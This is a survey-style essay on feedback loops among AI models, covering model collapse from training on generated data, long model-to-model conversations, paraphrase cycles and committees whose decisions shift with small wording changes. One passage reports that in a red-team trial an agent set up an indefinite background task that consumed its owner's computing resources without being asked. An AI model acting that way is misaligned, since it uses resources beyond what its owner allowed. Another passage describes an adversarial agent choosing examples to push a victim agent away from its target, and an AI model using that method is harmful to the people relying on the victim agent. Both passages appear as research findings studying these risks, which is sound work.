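Narang and colleagues' condition gives about 1.105 here, so it correctly does not guarantee that the forecasts will settle. If the influence of the other's forecast were 0.4, the condition would give 0.91, and the forecasts would settle. But the condition uses only the sizes of the effects, not their signs, so an influence of −0.6 would also give 1.105. In that case, the common error would vanish and the two forecasts would move apart instead.

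Retraining A and B in smaller steps can't stop this kind of runaway growth, but including data that the forecasts haven't influenced can. If such data made up a fifth of each training set, the growth factor would fall to 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, and both forecasts would settle.

### Models that train on generated data

A generative model affects later training data more directly, because its own output can become the data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each generation's output replaces the earlier data. Its theory begins with a model that copies its training data's frequencies perfectly. Even this model loses information, because a finite sample can miss rare items. An item with a 1% share has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples, and once it is missing, no later generation can bring it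 back. Eventually only one item remains, and each item's chance of being that one equals its original share, as in the voter model.

They also tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. A copy trained on the real text had a perplexity of 34, where lower scores mean better predictions of text. Later generations, trained only on generated text, scored 20 to 28 points worse. Their output shifted towards text that the original model found likely, but also included some that the original would never have produced. When each generation kept a random 10% of the real text, performance fell only slightly, although those models also trained for twice as many passes over the data.

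In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that developers usually add new data to old data instead of replacing the old data. They trained small language models on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data were synthetic. The error rose over successive generations of models when generated stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

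Linear regression shows why accumulating data keeps the error bounded when each model trains on earlier models' outputs. Suppose every generation produces a batch of the same size, and count the first model's squared error as 1. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds another 1. If the batches accumulate, the previous model already fits all the older batches, so the i-th model differs from it only because of the noise in the newest batch. That batch is 1/i of the data, so it adds 1/i² to the squared error. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

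| Training set | Squared error of the 100th model |
|---|---|
| Newest batch only | 100 |
| Newest output only, but i times as much in generation i | 5.2 |
| All batches so far, including the real one | 1.63 |

The error in the middle row still grows without limit, though slowly, so the benefit of accumulating data doesn't come only from having more of it. Even a bounded error can make a model worse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which accumulation produced a worse final model than training on real data alone. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' test on pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly even with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

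A recent survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), describes the same pattern in image generators and language models that retrain on their own output. Variety falls, rare cases disappear and performance declines, and without human data as an anchor, quality drops every round. (Language models can also lose variety in conversation without any retraining, which the next section covers.)

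### Models that train on one another's output

Most of this research follows one model and its descendants, but text on the internet comes from many models. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) gave each developer some private real data and access to a shared real dataset. In every round, all the models added generated data to a common pool, and every developer trained on a mixture of private, shared and generated data.

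For linear regression, they showed that the mean and variance of the models' parameters converge if the spectral radius of the matrix that carries errors from one round to the next is below 1. When the generated data cover the same range of inputs as the real data, this condition holds for any fixed share of generated data below 100%. At 100%, the variance grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Small to moderate shares could make every model more accurate than it was at the start, because the generated data pass on some of the information in each developer's private data.

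Vu and colleagues then trained three copies of OPT-350m for 15 generations. One copy had private data on school mathematics, and the other two had different sets of science questions. Without generated data, a model's loss on another model's speciality was around 3, against around 2 for the specialist. When half of the training data came from the common pool, the loss fell to around 2, and the models performed almost alike. Each model had gained knowledge it previously lacked, but the group had lost some of its diversity. The models were small and, by design, every developer kept its original real data.

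Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, dropped that guarantee and allowed any pattern of who trains on whose output. They treat real data, and any model that never retrains, as fixed sources. A model *collapses* in their sense if its error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. (Shumailov and colleagues use the word mainly for lost variety, which is a different failure.)

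The mathematics resembles DeGroot's averaging with fresh noise in every round. A model's new parameters are roughly a weighted average of its sources' parameters plus a sampling error. In a group that trains only on its own output, nothing pulls the average back towards the truth, so the sampling errors accumulate. If fresh real data makes up a share s of a single model's training data in every round, its old errors are multiplied by 1 − s each time. Its squared error then levels off at 1/[1 − (1 − s)²] times that of a model trained only on real data, which is about 5.3 times for a share of 10% and 1.3 times for a share of 50%.

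When several models train on one another's outputs, including some real data in a model's training does not always prevent collapse. Suppose three models train only on one another, and a fourth takes half of its data from one of them and half from the real world. The fourth model's error includes half of its source's error, or a quarter in squared terms. Since the source's error grows without limit, so does the fourth model's, and a larger share of real data only slows the growth. Wu and colleagues prove, for linear regression and a broad class of other statistical models, that a model collapses if and only if it receives data, directly or through other models, from a learning model that gets no data from a fixed source, even indirectly.

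A single new link can therefore make every model in a network collapse. In one of their examples, a model that never retrains supplies data to four others, and none of them collapses. If that model starts to train on the output of one of the four, the two form a closed loop that supplies data to the other three, and all five collapse, including one that also uses real data. In simulations with 50 rounds of retraining, errors in the original network stayed below five times those of models trained on real data. With the extra link, errors grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, and the largest exceeded 80 times that baseline. Image generators trained on handwritten digits and on small photographs showed the same contrast, although the theorems don't cover them.

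The theorems describe what happens after unlimited rounds, but a few rounds may do little damage. After five rounds, a model that trains only on its own output has about six times the squared error of a model trained on real data, and that error could still be small if the training set is large enough. The rule also assumes that every link keeps supplying at least a fixed share of the receiving model's data, so it doesn't cover a developer who gradually reduces the share from an unreliable source.

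Applying the rule to real models requires knowing which models train on which others' output. Vu and colleagues examined the documentation of the Llama, GPT and Phi model families and found that reports published after 2023 no longer gave specific details of the training data.

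## Language models in long conversation with one another

In a conversation, the models' parameters stay fixed and the state is the text so far. At each update, one model reads that text and adds a reply. Only experiments can show how most such conversations behave over hundreds of turns, but one simple version has an exact solution.

### Two agents and one shared answer

Suppose agents A and B take turns revising a number. A always moves it halfway to 0, and B moves it halfway to 1. If the number starts at 1, A changes it to 0.5, B to 0.75, A to 0.375 and B to 0.688. It approaches a cycle of 1/3 after A's turns and 2/3 after B's. Each turn halves any disturbance, so the loop gain over a full round is 1/4, and the number approaches the same cycle from any starting value. Neither agent reaches its target, but someone who read only A's messages would see the number converge to 1/3.

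If A moves the number a fraction a of the way to 0 on each turn, and B moves it a fraction b of the way to 1, the number after B's turn approaches b/(a + b − ab), and the number after A's turn approaches 1 − a times that. Smaller steps narrow the swing, so with a = b = 0.1 the number eventually alternates between about 0.47 and 0.53. If the fractions differ, the number settles closer to the target of the agent with the larger one. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, it alternates between about 0.73 and 0.81.

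Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*, analyse the same process for answers that are lists of numbers. Their agents are small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. The researchers trained them to read some example data and the current answer, and to work out one gradient step towards the answer that fits the data best. If x is the answer after A's turn and y the answer after B's, then

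x(t+1) = y(t) − ηS_A[y(t) − x*] and y(t+1) = x(t+1) − ηS_B[x(t+1) − y*],

where x* and y* are the two targets and η is the step size. The matrices S_A and S_B come from the examples in each agent's prompt and determine how strongly the agent pulls in each direction. For a single number, ηS_A and ηS_B are the fractions a and b.

With small steps, each agent's final error, meaning its distance from its own target, depends on the ratio of the two pulls. If B pulls three times as hard as A in every direction, A's error is about three quarters of the distance between the two targets, and B's is about a quarter.

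B can also reach its target exactly while A keeps a permanent error. With a single number, this requires b = 1. B then restores the number to 1 on every turn, and A never gets it below 1 − a. With a list, B has to move the answer all the way to its target only in the direction in which A pushes it away. An attacker who knows A's examples and target can calculate that direction and choose B's examples to match.

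The same knowledge can help A. Suppose B knows that A always moves the number a quarter of the way to A's target. When A moves it from 0.8 to 0.6, B can work out that the target is 0 and move the number straight there. Cosentino and colleagues prove the general version, in which the helper, here B, changes its own target every turn.

Cosentino and colleagues also ran the attack with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as both attacker and victim. The attacker's error fell to nearly zero and the victim's levelled off well above it, as the theory predicts. But the prompt gave GPT-5-mini the formula for the gradient and the exact numbers to put into it, and an outside program then took the step. As in Itkin's experiments with late correction, the set-up imposed the rule under test. The result shows that the model can do the arithmetic, but it isn't evidence that a reply in an ordinary conversation works like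 a gradient step, and Cosentino and colleagues don't claim that it is.

### What counts as settling

In an ordinary conversation, the full text never repeats, because every reply makes it longer. If the models read only the latest part, up to a fixed length, the text they read can repeat. Models that always pick the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) must then eventually repeat themselves exactly, because there are only finitely many texts of that length. This guarantee has no practical value, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. If the models instead sample their tokens and give every token some chance, the text they read has a single long-run distribution regardless of how the conversation starts, but the effect of the starting text could take far longer than any experiment to fade.

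Researchers judge whether a conversation has settled by some summary of its text. Two agents that thank each other in different words on every turn have settled in meaning but not in wording. Two agents that move between poetry, mathematics and cooking, always spending about a third of their time on each, have settled only in their distribution of topics.

Researchers usually compare the wording of two texts by counting the words they share or the edits that turn one into the other. They compare meaning using an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two embeddings is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

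### Conversations without a topic

In the main experiment of *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, three copies of a model talked to one another for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or reward. They could look up their earlier exchanges but received no outside input. The researchers ran the experiment three times for each of five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and compared the embeddings of successive ten-round blocks.

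The models kept introducing new words until the end, but the meaning of their conversations soon stopped moving away from its starting point. Over the last 500 rounds, the average distance from the first ten rounds was only 0.192. Separate runs of the same model also stayed fairly close to one another. On a similar measure, Reddit threads on matched topics moved 0.14 further from their starting points than the models' conversations did.

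The researchers call this *semantic collapse*, and it happens without any retraining on generated data. The term is rather strong for what they measured, since a conversation could stay at a constant distance from its start and still keep reaching new subjects. The researchers therefore also measured how varied the meanings are within a stretch of text. Variety fell by only 0.020 between the early and late parts of the runs, whereas the gap between the Reddit threads and the models was 0.313 on a similar scale, so the models' conversations were probably narrow almost from the beginning.

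The level at which a run settles is also hard to forecast. A curve fitted to the first 50 rounds predicted it with an average error of 0.060, about as large as the spread between runs.

The paper tested thirteen ways of restoring variety, mostly in runs of 200 rounds, and none worked reliably. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0 to 2 made Phi-4 use about 36 times as many different words. But the average distance of its output from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02, perhaps because the embedding model represents all strings of nearly random words similarly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded diversity moved separate runs further apart, but only because each run repeated its own nonsense.

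Mixing models from different developers didn't help either, nor did rewriting the prompts, adding agents or injecting random disturbances every 30 rounds. Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement.

### Paraphrase cycles

Repeated paraphrasing is a simpler loop than conversation, and it settles into a more regular pattern. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. Each version came to resemble the one two rounds earlier. In a sentence about the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini changed "safeguard" to "protection" and then back to "safeguard".

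The researchers scored this pattern as 1 minus the average edit distance between each version and the one two rounds before. English sentences scored 0.60 with Llama 3 70B, 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.86 with Qwen2.5-7B. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so a high score alone isn't proof of a cycle. But when the researchers compared all pairs of rounds, they found two clusters, one of odd-numbered versions and one of even-numbered versions.

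The cycle makes sense because the original text is itself a valid paraphrase of its paraphrase, so a model can follow its instructions by going back to it. Similar cycles appeared in other reversible tasks, such as polishing a text and translating it back and forth. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and required the new one to differ from both the previous and current versions, it settled into a three-step cycle instead.

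The two-step cycle persisted when different models took turns, when the program picked one of four prompts at random, and at higher temperatures until the text became nonsense. A prompt asking for more varied grammar weakened it, lowering the score from 0.80 to 0.67. Changing 5% of the text after every round by replacing words with synonyms had little effect, lowering the score from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

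However, the design encouraged repetition because in each round the model produced ten candidates and the program passed on the most probable one. Choosing among the candidates at random weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning, and Wang and colleagues recommend this.

Repeated rewriting can also lose facts. In a test that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-3.5 rewrote news articles eight times in different styles. The share of factual questions answered correctly fell from about 96% on the original articles to under 60% after the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

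### Models that talk to themselves

In May 2025, Anthropic reported in a system card, a document about a model's tests and behaviour, that copies of Claude talking freely to one another tended to drift into profuse gratitude and increasingly abstract spiritual or meditative language. Anthropic named this common end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested whether other models also reach the blissful state. Each of six models, from six developers, held 60-message conversations with itself. Several reached the state, but not all did. The paper also cites work by Ko and Geiping in which self-conversations settled into states specific to each model. One would test whether such an end state is stable by disturbing a conversation and seeing whether it returns to that state.

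After the conversations, Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the models requests from safety tests. The models responded safely more often than before, and the conversations that had reached the blissful state led to the best responses overall. Settling into this state wasn't harmful by this measure, but it would still be a failure for two agents with work to do.

### Discussions with a concrete task

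In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) had groups of two, three or five models discuss how to label the theme of an online comment. Each model proposed a short label, then revised it for one to five rounds, reading one-sentence summaries of the earlier turns. The study used 500 comments for each combination of group size and number of rounds, producing 7,500 discussions.

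Whether the groups converged depends on the measure. The labels shared more words over time, but the average cosine similarity of their embeddings barely rose. The researchers also estimated the labels' *intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of independent ways they differ.

| Group size | Intrinsic dimension at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 models | 13.55 | 13.11 |
| 3 models | 7.94 | 0.64 |
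| 5 models | 7.66 | 0.42 |

By this measure, variety nearly disappeared in the larger groups but hardly changed in pairs. Values below 1 are hard to interpret as a number of directions and probably mean that many labels had become almost identical.

Agreement improved some labels and made others worse. In one discussion, five models started with variants such as "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes" and "Gendered Representation in Mining Media", and all settled on "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media", which kept the main idea. In another, distinct labels about misguided compassion, an enabling culture and blame for policy merged into "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique". Parfenova and colleagues count this as a loss of nuance, although every measure of agreement improved.

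### Exchanges that don't end

Agents' instructions can also keep a conversation going indefinitely. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which researchers looked for weaknesses in AI agents with access to email, chat and files. One researcher told two agents to respond to each other's chat messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

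The agents turned the conversation into a joint project rather than repeating themselves. They designed a protocol for coordination and wrote it up as a reusable skill. Flux also set up a background task to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. This used the owner's computing resources for work the owner had not requested. It could happen without either agent malfunctioning, because the instruction required a reply to every message and gave no condition for stopping.

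Other attempts to create a loop in the same trial ended quickly. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, Ash stopped after about three minutes. When Ash and Flux were only supposed to compare notes on recent projects, Flux mistook its own messages for those of another copy, then resolved the confusion and ended the conversation after about six minutes. These are single cases, so they can't show how often such loops occur.

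### Why closed conversations settle

This settling could result from the accumulated text, what the models learned in training, their prompts, or the lack of new input from outside. The experiments only partly distinguish between these explanations.

The accumulated text may cause the settling, because language models tend to continue patterns they have just read. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* identified components in Llama 3 8B that find earlier sequences in the conversation and make them more likely to recur. These components' retrieval of earlier text strengthened modestly over the rounds. But models can settle without a long history. Wang and colleagues' models saw only the latest version of the text and still fell into a cycle. In the topic-free conversations, removing GPT-4-mini's memory made the meanings less varied. A single model that kept reading its own output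 levelled off in the same way, so a partner isn't necessary either.

Similar training would explain why mixing models helped so little, both in paraphrasing and in the topic-free conversations. Wang and colleagues also found that Llama 3 8B assigned rising probabilities to successive paraphrases by other models, which suggests that the models prefer some of the same wordings.

However, the models don't all end up producing the same kind of text. After the topic-free conversations, a classifier could still recognise which of the five models had produced a text. It gave the right model an average probability between 0.72 and 0.99, where guessing would give 0.20. The training common to all models may cause the narrowing, while each model's own training determines what kind of text it ends up producing.

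Sycophancy, a tendency to agree too readily with the other party, and safety training seem less important. Reducing sycophancy by 58% in Llama 3 8B did not increase variety, and two models with weakened safety training also settled. These tests don't rule out other parts of the models' training as a cause.

Prompts affect how strongly a group converges. In the annotation discussions, three models reached an average word overlap of 0.77 after four rounds when the prompt defined what a label is, but only 0.36 when it asked for a social scientist's summary. In the topic-free conversations, though, none of the six alternative prompts prevented the narrowing.

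The lack of outside input remains the least tested explanation. The Reddit comparison is consistent with it, since people bring in new experiences, but people also differ from language models in many other ways. The random disturbances are a poor substitute for information because their effects fade quickly. In the turn-taking model, if a single disturbance pushes the number away from its cycle by 0.5, less than 0.01 of that push remains after three rounds.

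A source that keeps supplying outside information has a lasting effect. Suppose a third agent joins A and B and, on each of its turns, moves the number halfway to a target z that comes from outside. The number measured after each of these turns approaches 2/7 + 4z/7, which is 2/7 when z is 0 and 6/7 when z is 1. A direct test with language models would give one group new documents throughout a conversation and another group equally long texts that repeat information it already has.

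A concrete task can provide part of this outside input. In the annotation discussions, every model received the original comment again on each turn, and the labels in both examples stayed on the subject of their comments. But one group still merged its labels about compassion, so a fixed source can keep a discussion on its subject without preserving the detail.

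## How small changes alter a group's decision

A single run can't show whether a group of language models would have reached a different decision if the task had been worded slightly differently. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) tested this in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, using committees of five agents that discussed policy questions for 20 rounds.

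### The committee experiments

The 12 scenarios covered immigration, health, income support, climate, online speech and AI governance. In one health scenario, the committee chose between single-payer insurance, a public option and regulated competition among insurers. In every round, each agent wrote an argument and stated its preferences among the options as numbers that added up to 1. After the last round, the agents cast private ballots and another agent counted them.

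In one arm of the study, Shimao and colleagues removed chance by running the committees on a single graphics processor, with every agent always picking its most probable next token. They confirmed that exact reruns gave identical results, then changed only the text of the scenarios. Each scenario had 20 versions: the original, ten rewordings written by an AI and nine versions with only the formatting changed. They checked by hand that the facts, options and constraints stayed the same.

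The other arm sent the same text through commercial interfaces, usually 20 times, at temperature 0. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the program divides the scores by the *temperature* before turning them into probabilities. If the two leading tokens' scores differ by 1, the split between the two is 73% to 27% at temperature 1 and 99.995% to 0.005% at temperature 0.1. At temperature 0, the program always picks the token with the highest score.

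A model can give different outputs for the same input because computers round their sums, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) notes that the results also differ between types of hardware. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later reply then builds on different text.

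### Measuring how fast runs separate

Shimao and colleagues averaged the five agents' preferences in each round and measured the straight-line distance between the averages of different runs. If one run averages 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three options and another averages 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. D(t) is the mean distance over all pairs of runs in round t. They fitted a straight line to the natural logarithm of D(t) over rounds 3 to 20. If the line's slope is λ, the distance grows by a factor of e^λ per round and e^(17λ) from round 3 to round 20.

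The commercial runs of the health scenario gave these rates:

| Committee | Fitted rate per round | Growth over 17 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
| Mixed models, assigned roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

Even at the highest rate, the distance takes about seven rounds to double. In the rule 4x(1 − x), it typically doubles every round.

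In the deterministic arm, runs with different wordings diverged in nearly all the scenarios and often ended in different decisions. In the health scenario, formatting changes alone made the runs diverge. When the same agents judged once, without discussion, their collective decision often depended less on the wording, though not in every scenario. So wording affects individual judgments even without discussion, and discussion tends to increase the effect.

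### Roles, the chair, memory and mixed models

The assigned roles (a chair and advocates for welfare, rights, equity and security) had their largest effect in an immigration scenario. Without roles, committees of GPT-4.1-mini formed a majority in the first round and reached the same decision in all 20 runs. With roles, nine of the 20 runs ended in a decision other than the most common one, and the fitted rate rose from 0.0045 to 0.0838. Roles also raised the rate for the four other models tested on that scenario.

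At temperature 0, assigning roles raised the rate in six of the 12 scenarios and lowered it in the other six, although the average was higher with roles (0.037 against 0.025). The paper states that committees of one model without roles are usually the least unstable design, but its table shows that this can be true in at most half of the scenarios.

The chair, instructed to help the committee reach a reasoned consensus, changed its preferred option an average of 2.8 times per run, while every other role averaged less than one change. When Shimao and colleagues deleted the chair's instructions but kept the agent, the rate in the immigration scenario fell to 0.0304 and all 20 runs reached the same decision, but the typical committee then needed 16 rounds to form a majority instead of two. Removing the instructions had an effect in the same direction in five scenarios, most clearly in immigration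 and health.

Shortening the agents' memory also reduced the separation. Cutting the memory depth from 15 past arguments to three lowered the rate in all four scenarios tested, and cutting it to one did the same in both scenarios where the researchers tried it. An argument that stays in memory longer can influence more replies, just as a slip in the naming game had more chances to spread when agents remembered it longer. The experiments did not measure whether shorter memory improved the decisions.

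Shimao and colleagues do not explain why the rate was lower when they combined roles with mixed models. Roles may have lowered it by making agents less likely to change their positions. In the immigration scenario, the rights advocate changed its preferred option only about once in 11 runs. Roles introduce disagreement into a committee of identical agents, which starts out nearly unanimous. A mixed committee probably disagrees already, so roles may mainly tie each agent to a position, as first opinions do in the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

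The difference between 0.0947 and 0.0519 could also be chance. The immigration committee with roles had a rate of 0.0838 at temperature 0, 0.0879 at 0.00001, 0.0400 at 0.0001 and 0.0971 at 0.01, although these settings are almost the same in practice. The spread of those four rates is larger than the difference, so someone would need to repeat the experiment to tell whether the difference is real.

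### What the growth rates can show

Shimao and colleagues describe their rates as practical indices of instability and do not claim to have proved chaos. The rates could be positive for several reasons other than chaos.

In the commercial arm, rounding noise enters at every reply, not just at the start. If each round adds a small random step to a committee's preferences, and the agents neither amplify nor dampen it, the typical distance between runs grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Fitting a line to the logarithm of that curve over rounds 3 to 20 gives a rate of about 0.051, almost the same as the rates for both committees with roles in the health scenario. Amplification therefore isn't needed to explain those two rates. The rate of 0.0947 for mixed models is harder to explain this way.

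The deterministic arm has no such noise, but a growing distance still doesn't imply chaos. In the magnet equation with a majority force of 1.2, groups that start with leads of 0.01 and −0.01 move apart on average until their leads reach 0.66 and −0.66, and then stay there. The gap grows 66-fold even though both groups settle. Committees that start near the boundary between two basins of attraction would behave the same way. Also, if the agents reread the scenario in each round, its wording influences them throughout the run, so the experiment tests more than a small difference at the start.

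The window is also too short to identify exponential growth. A distance that rises from 1 to 2.5 is 1.75 halfway through if the growth is linear and 1.58 if it is exponential. Shimao and colleagues shuffled the order of the rounds to test whether the rise in one condition was due to chance. It almost certainly wasn't, but the test can't show whether the rise was linear or exponential.

Finally, the distances have an upper limit. With three options, two committees can be at most √2 apart, and the average over all pairs of 20 runs can't exceed about 0.99. Runs that start far apart have little room to separate, so they can have a low growth rate even if their decisions differ widely.

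This may explain an odd result from a smaller commercial test, in which six rewordings of the immigration scenario gave a rate of 0.030, compared with 0.0838 for identical text. The paper infers that rewording is a smaller disturbance than server noise, but the reworded runs contained server noise too. Two of the six also ended in a different decision from the other four, but this is weak evidence of an effect from wording, since nine of the 20 unchanged runs had departed from the most common decision.

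A committee can repeat itself exactly when rerun and still change its decision when only the wording or layout changes. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make a committee of commercial models repeatable. Discussion probably often amplifies the effect of wording, based on the comparison with agents that judged once. The fitted rates are too uncertain to rank committee designs.

### Follow-up experiments

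No other research group appears to have repeated the committee experiment. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026), by two of the original researchers, follows it up with a committee of Qwen2.5-7B agents on the health scenario. They looked for tokens chosen by a narrow margin, nudged the model's internal activations once at that point, and checked whether the next ten tokens changed. Those tokens changed in 11.8% of trials at narrow margins and in none at wide margins.

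Shimao and Khern-am-nuai then let the committee continue from 15 of the changed texts. All 15 discussions stayed different in wording, but only four showed a change in preferences or the decision, and three of those ended in a different decision. Because the researchers selected these cases, the proportions don't indicate how often one changed token matters in practice. They also ran no matching test on a single agent, so it is unclear how much the group added to the effect.

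*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an independent test of amplification. Its agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a persona written in either a plain or a more descriptive format. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, the descriptive format cut cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%. When GPT-5.2 played four simple programs, such as one that always defects, the change in format shifted its cooperation by only 27 percentage points on average. Playing another agent instead of the programs also increased the effect of format by 46 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 29 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it by 9 points for DeepSeek-V3.2.

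Part of the increase may come from changing both agents at once. Suppose the new format directly lowers an agent's cooperation by 20 points, and each agent also cooperates half a point less for every point the other's cooperation falls. An agent with the new format then cooperates 20 points less against an opponent that doesn't react, about 27 points less against one that reacts but keeps the old format, and 40 points less if both have the new format.

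Ye and colleagues simulated 100 social-media users with AI agents. Changing how much the agents remembered altered how strongly they grouped by opinion for three models, but not for GPT-5.2.

### How much change comes from interaction

Agents that change their answers during a discussion and end up agreeing may not have been influenced by each other's messages, since copies of one model could each reconsider alone and arrive at the same answer. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations using five GPT-4o agents and 4,900 multiple-choice questions. The agents disagreed on 1,048 questions (21%), even though they all received the same prompt at temperature 0.

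For 1,040 of those questions, the researchers took each agent's first answer and ran three separate tests from it. The agent reconsidered alone, saw the other agents' answers, or saw their answers and reasoning. This gave 5,200 combinations of agent and question, which Hao and colleagues sorted as follows:

| What the agent did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
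| Held firm alone, but adopted a peer's answer on seeing the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Held firm in both those tests, but adopted a peer's answer on seeing the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Showed some other pattern of change | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

These shares depend on the order of sorting, because an agent that changed its answer on its own counts in the first row even if the others' messages would also have changed it.

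Random variation has no row of its own in the table because it can affect every test. Hao and colleagues measured it separately on 198 difficult science questions. When GPT-4o answered the same question twice without seeing its first answer, the two answers differed 22.4% of the time. When it was shown its earlier answer, it changed that answer 8.8% of the time if told to answer again and 16.7% if told to reconsider. The first row of the table therefore reflects both chance and the effect of that instruction.

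Random variation can also look like persuasion. An agent that changes its answer in 30% of calls, regardless of what it reads, will keep its answer in the first test and change it in the second 21% of the time. These cases count in the second row when the new answer happens to match a peer's.

The share of answers that change also differs widely between models. On questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when reconsidering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed 47.8% when it saw its peers' answers, so seeing other agents' answers can also make a model change its own less often.

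Exchanging messages did not make the final vote more accurate. The majority was right on 77.35% of the 4,900 questions whether the agents reconsidered alone or after reading one another's reasoning, though the exchange used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone. The study covered only one round of exchange, so it can't show whether these effects build up over more rounds.

Interaction affects some outcomes much more than others. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) measured the share of critical facts from news material that GPT-4.1 agents retained over three rounds. The share fell by 19.2 percentage points when each agent revised its own text alone and by 67.8 points in full discussion, so most of the loss in discussion came from the exchange between agents.

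### A procedure for testing a group

These experiments suggest five steps for testing whether a group's decisions are stable and whether interaction is responsible.

1. Rerun the unchanged group many times. The spread of its decisions is the noise against which to judge everything else. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) found that accuracy differences of one to five points between ways of running a committee fell within the variation between runs. Twenty identical decisions are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a different decision in up to 14% of runs.

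2. Reword the task without changing its meaning, and run each version several times. The wording matters if results vary more between versions than between reruns of one version. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), a test of single models that score robots' progress, the standard deviation was 0.52 across rewordings and 0.09 across repeated calls. People should check the rewordings. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of robot-control models, one author judged that 32% of the paraphrases an AI judge had passed changed the task. Formatting changes largely avoid this problem.

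3. Run the same agents without messages from one another, with the same number of calls and the same instruction to reconsider. Repeat the rewordings in this condition too. Discussion amplifies the effect of wording only if rewording changes more decisions with messages than without them. To detect a built-in tendency to agree with any statement, the tester can ask each agent about a claim and its negation, as *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) does.

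4. Use enough rounds. A ten-round test would have missed the majority in most of the immigration committees without a chair's instructions. Running a few groups for at least twice the planned length shows whether the distance between runs levels off, keeps growing or shrinks again.

5. Fix the criterion for convergence before looking at the results. It could be that no agent changes its preferred option for five rounds in a row and that the committee's average preferences move by less than 0.02 per round. A single round of agreement isn't enough, because some of the immigration committees with roles never kept a stable majority within 20 rounds. Runs that don't meet the criterion should count as unsettled, since dropping them would make the group look more stable than it is.

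## Agents in shared markets and on shared resources

Agents that trade in one market or run jobs on the same computers are coupled even if they never exchange a message, because each responds to a price, queue or load that they all help set.

### Programs that choose between machines

In the 1980s, programs on computer networks began to choose for themselves which machines to run on. Such a network has no central scheduler, as The Scientist's *The Ecology of Computation* explains, so each program acts on information that may be incomplete, inconsistent or late. Huberman and Hogg (1988), in *The Behavior of Computational Ecologies*, treated the programs as a population, and Jeffrey Kephart joined them in later work. For two machines, their model is

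df/dt = α[ρ(f(t − τ)) − f(t)],

where f is the share of programs on machine 1 and α is the rate at which each program reconsiders its choice. A program that reconsiders picks machine 1 with probability ρ, which depends on the load as it was a time τ ago. The division of programs is at rest where ρ(f) = f, whatever the delay, but delay can make that resting point unstable.

Suppose a tenth of the programs choose a machine again every second, and that tenth all pick the one with the smaller reported load. If the load figures are current, the share on machine 1 falls from 80% to about half and then alternates between 47% and 53%. If the figures are five seconds old, programs keep leaving machine 1 for five seconds after it has become the emptier one. The share falls to 28%, climbs to 72%, and repeats this cycle every 18 seconds.

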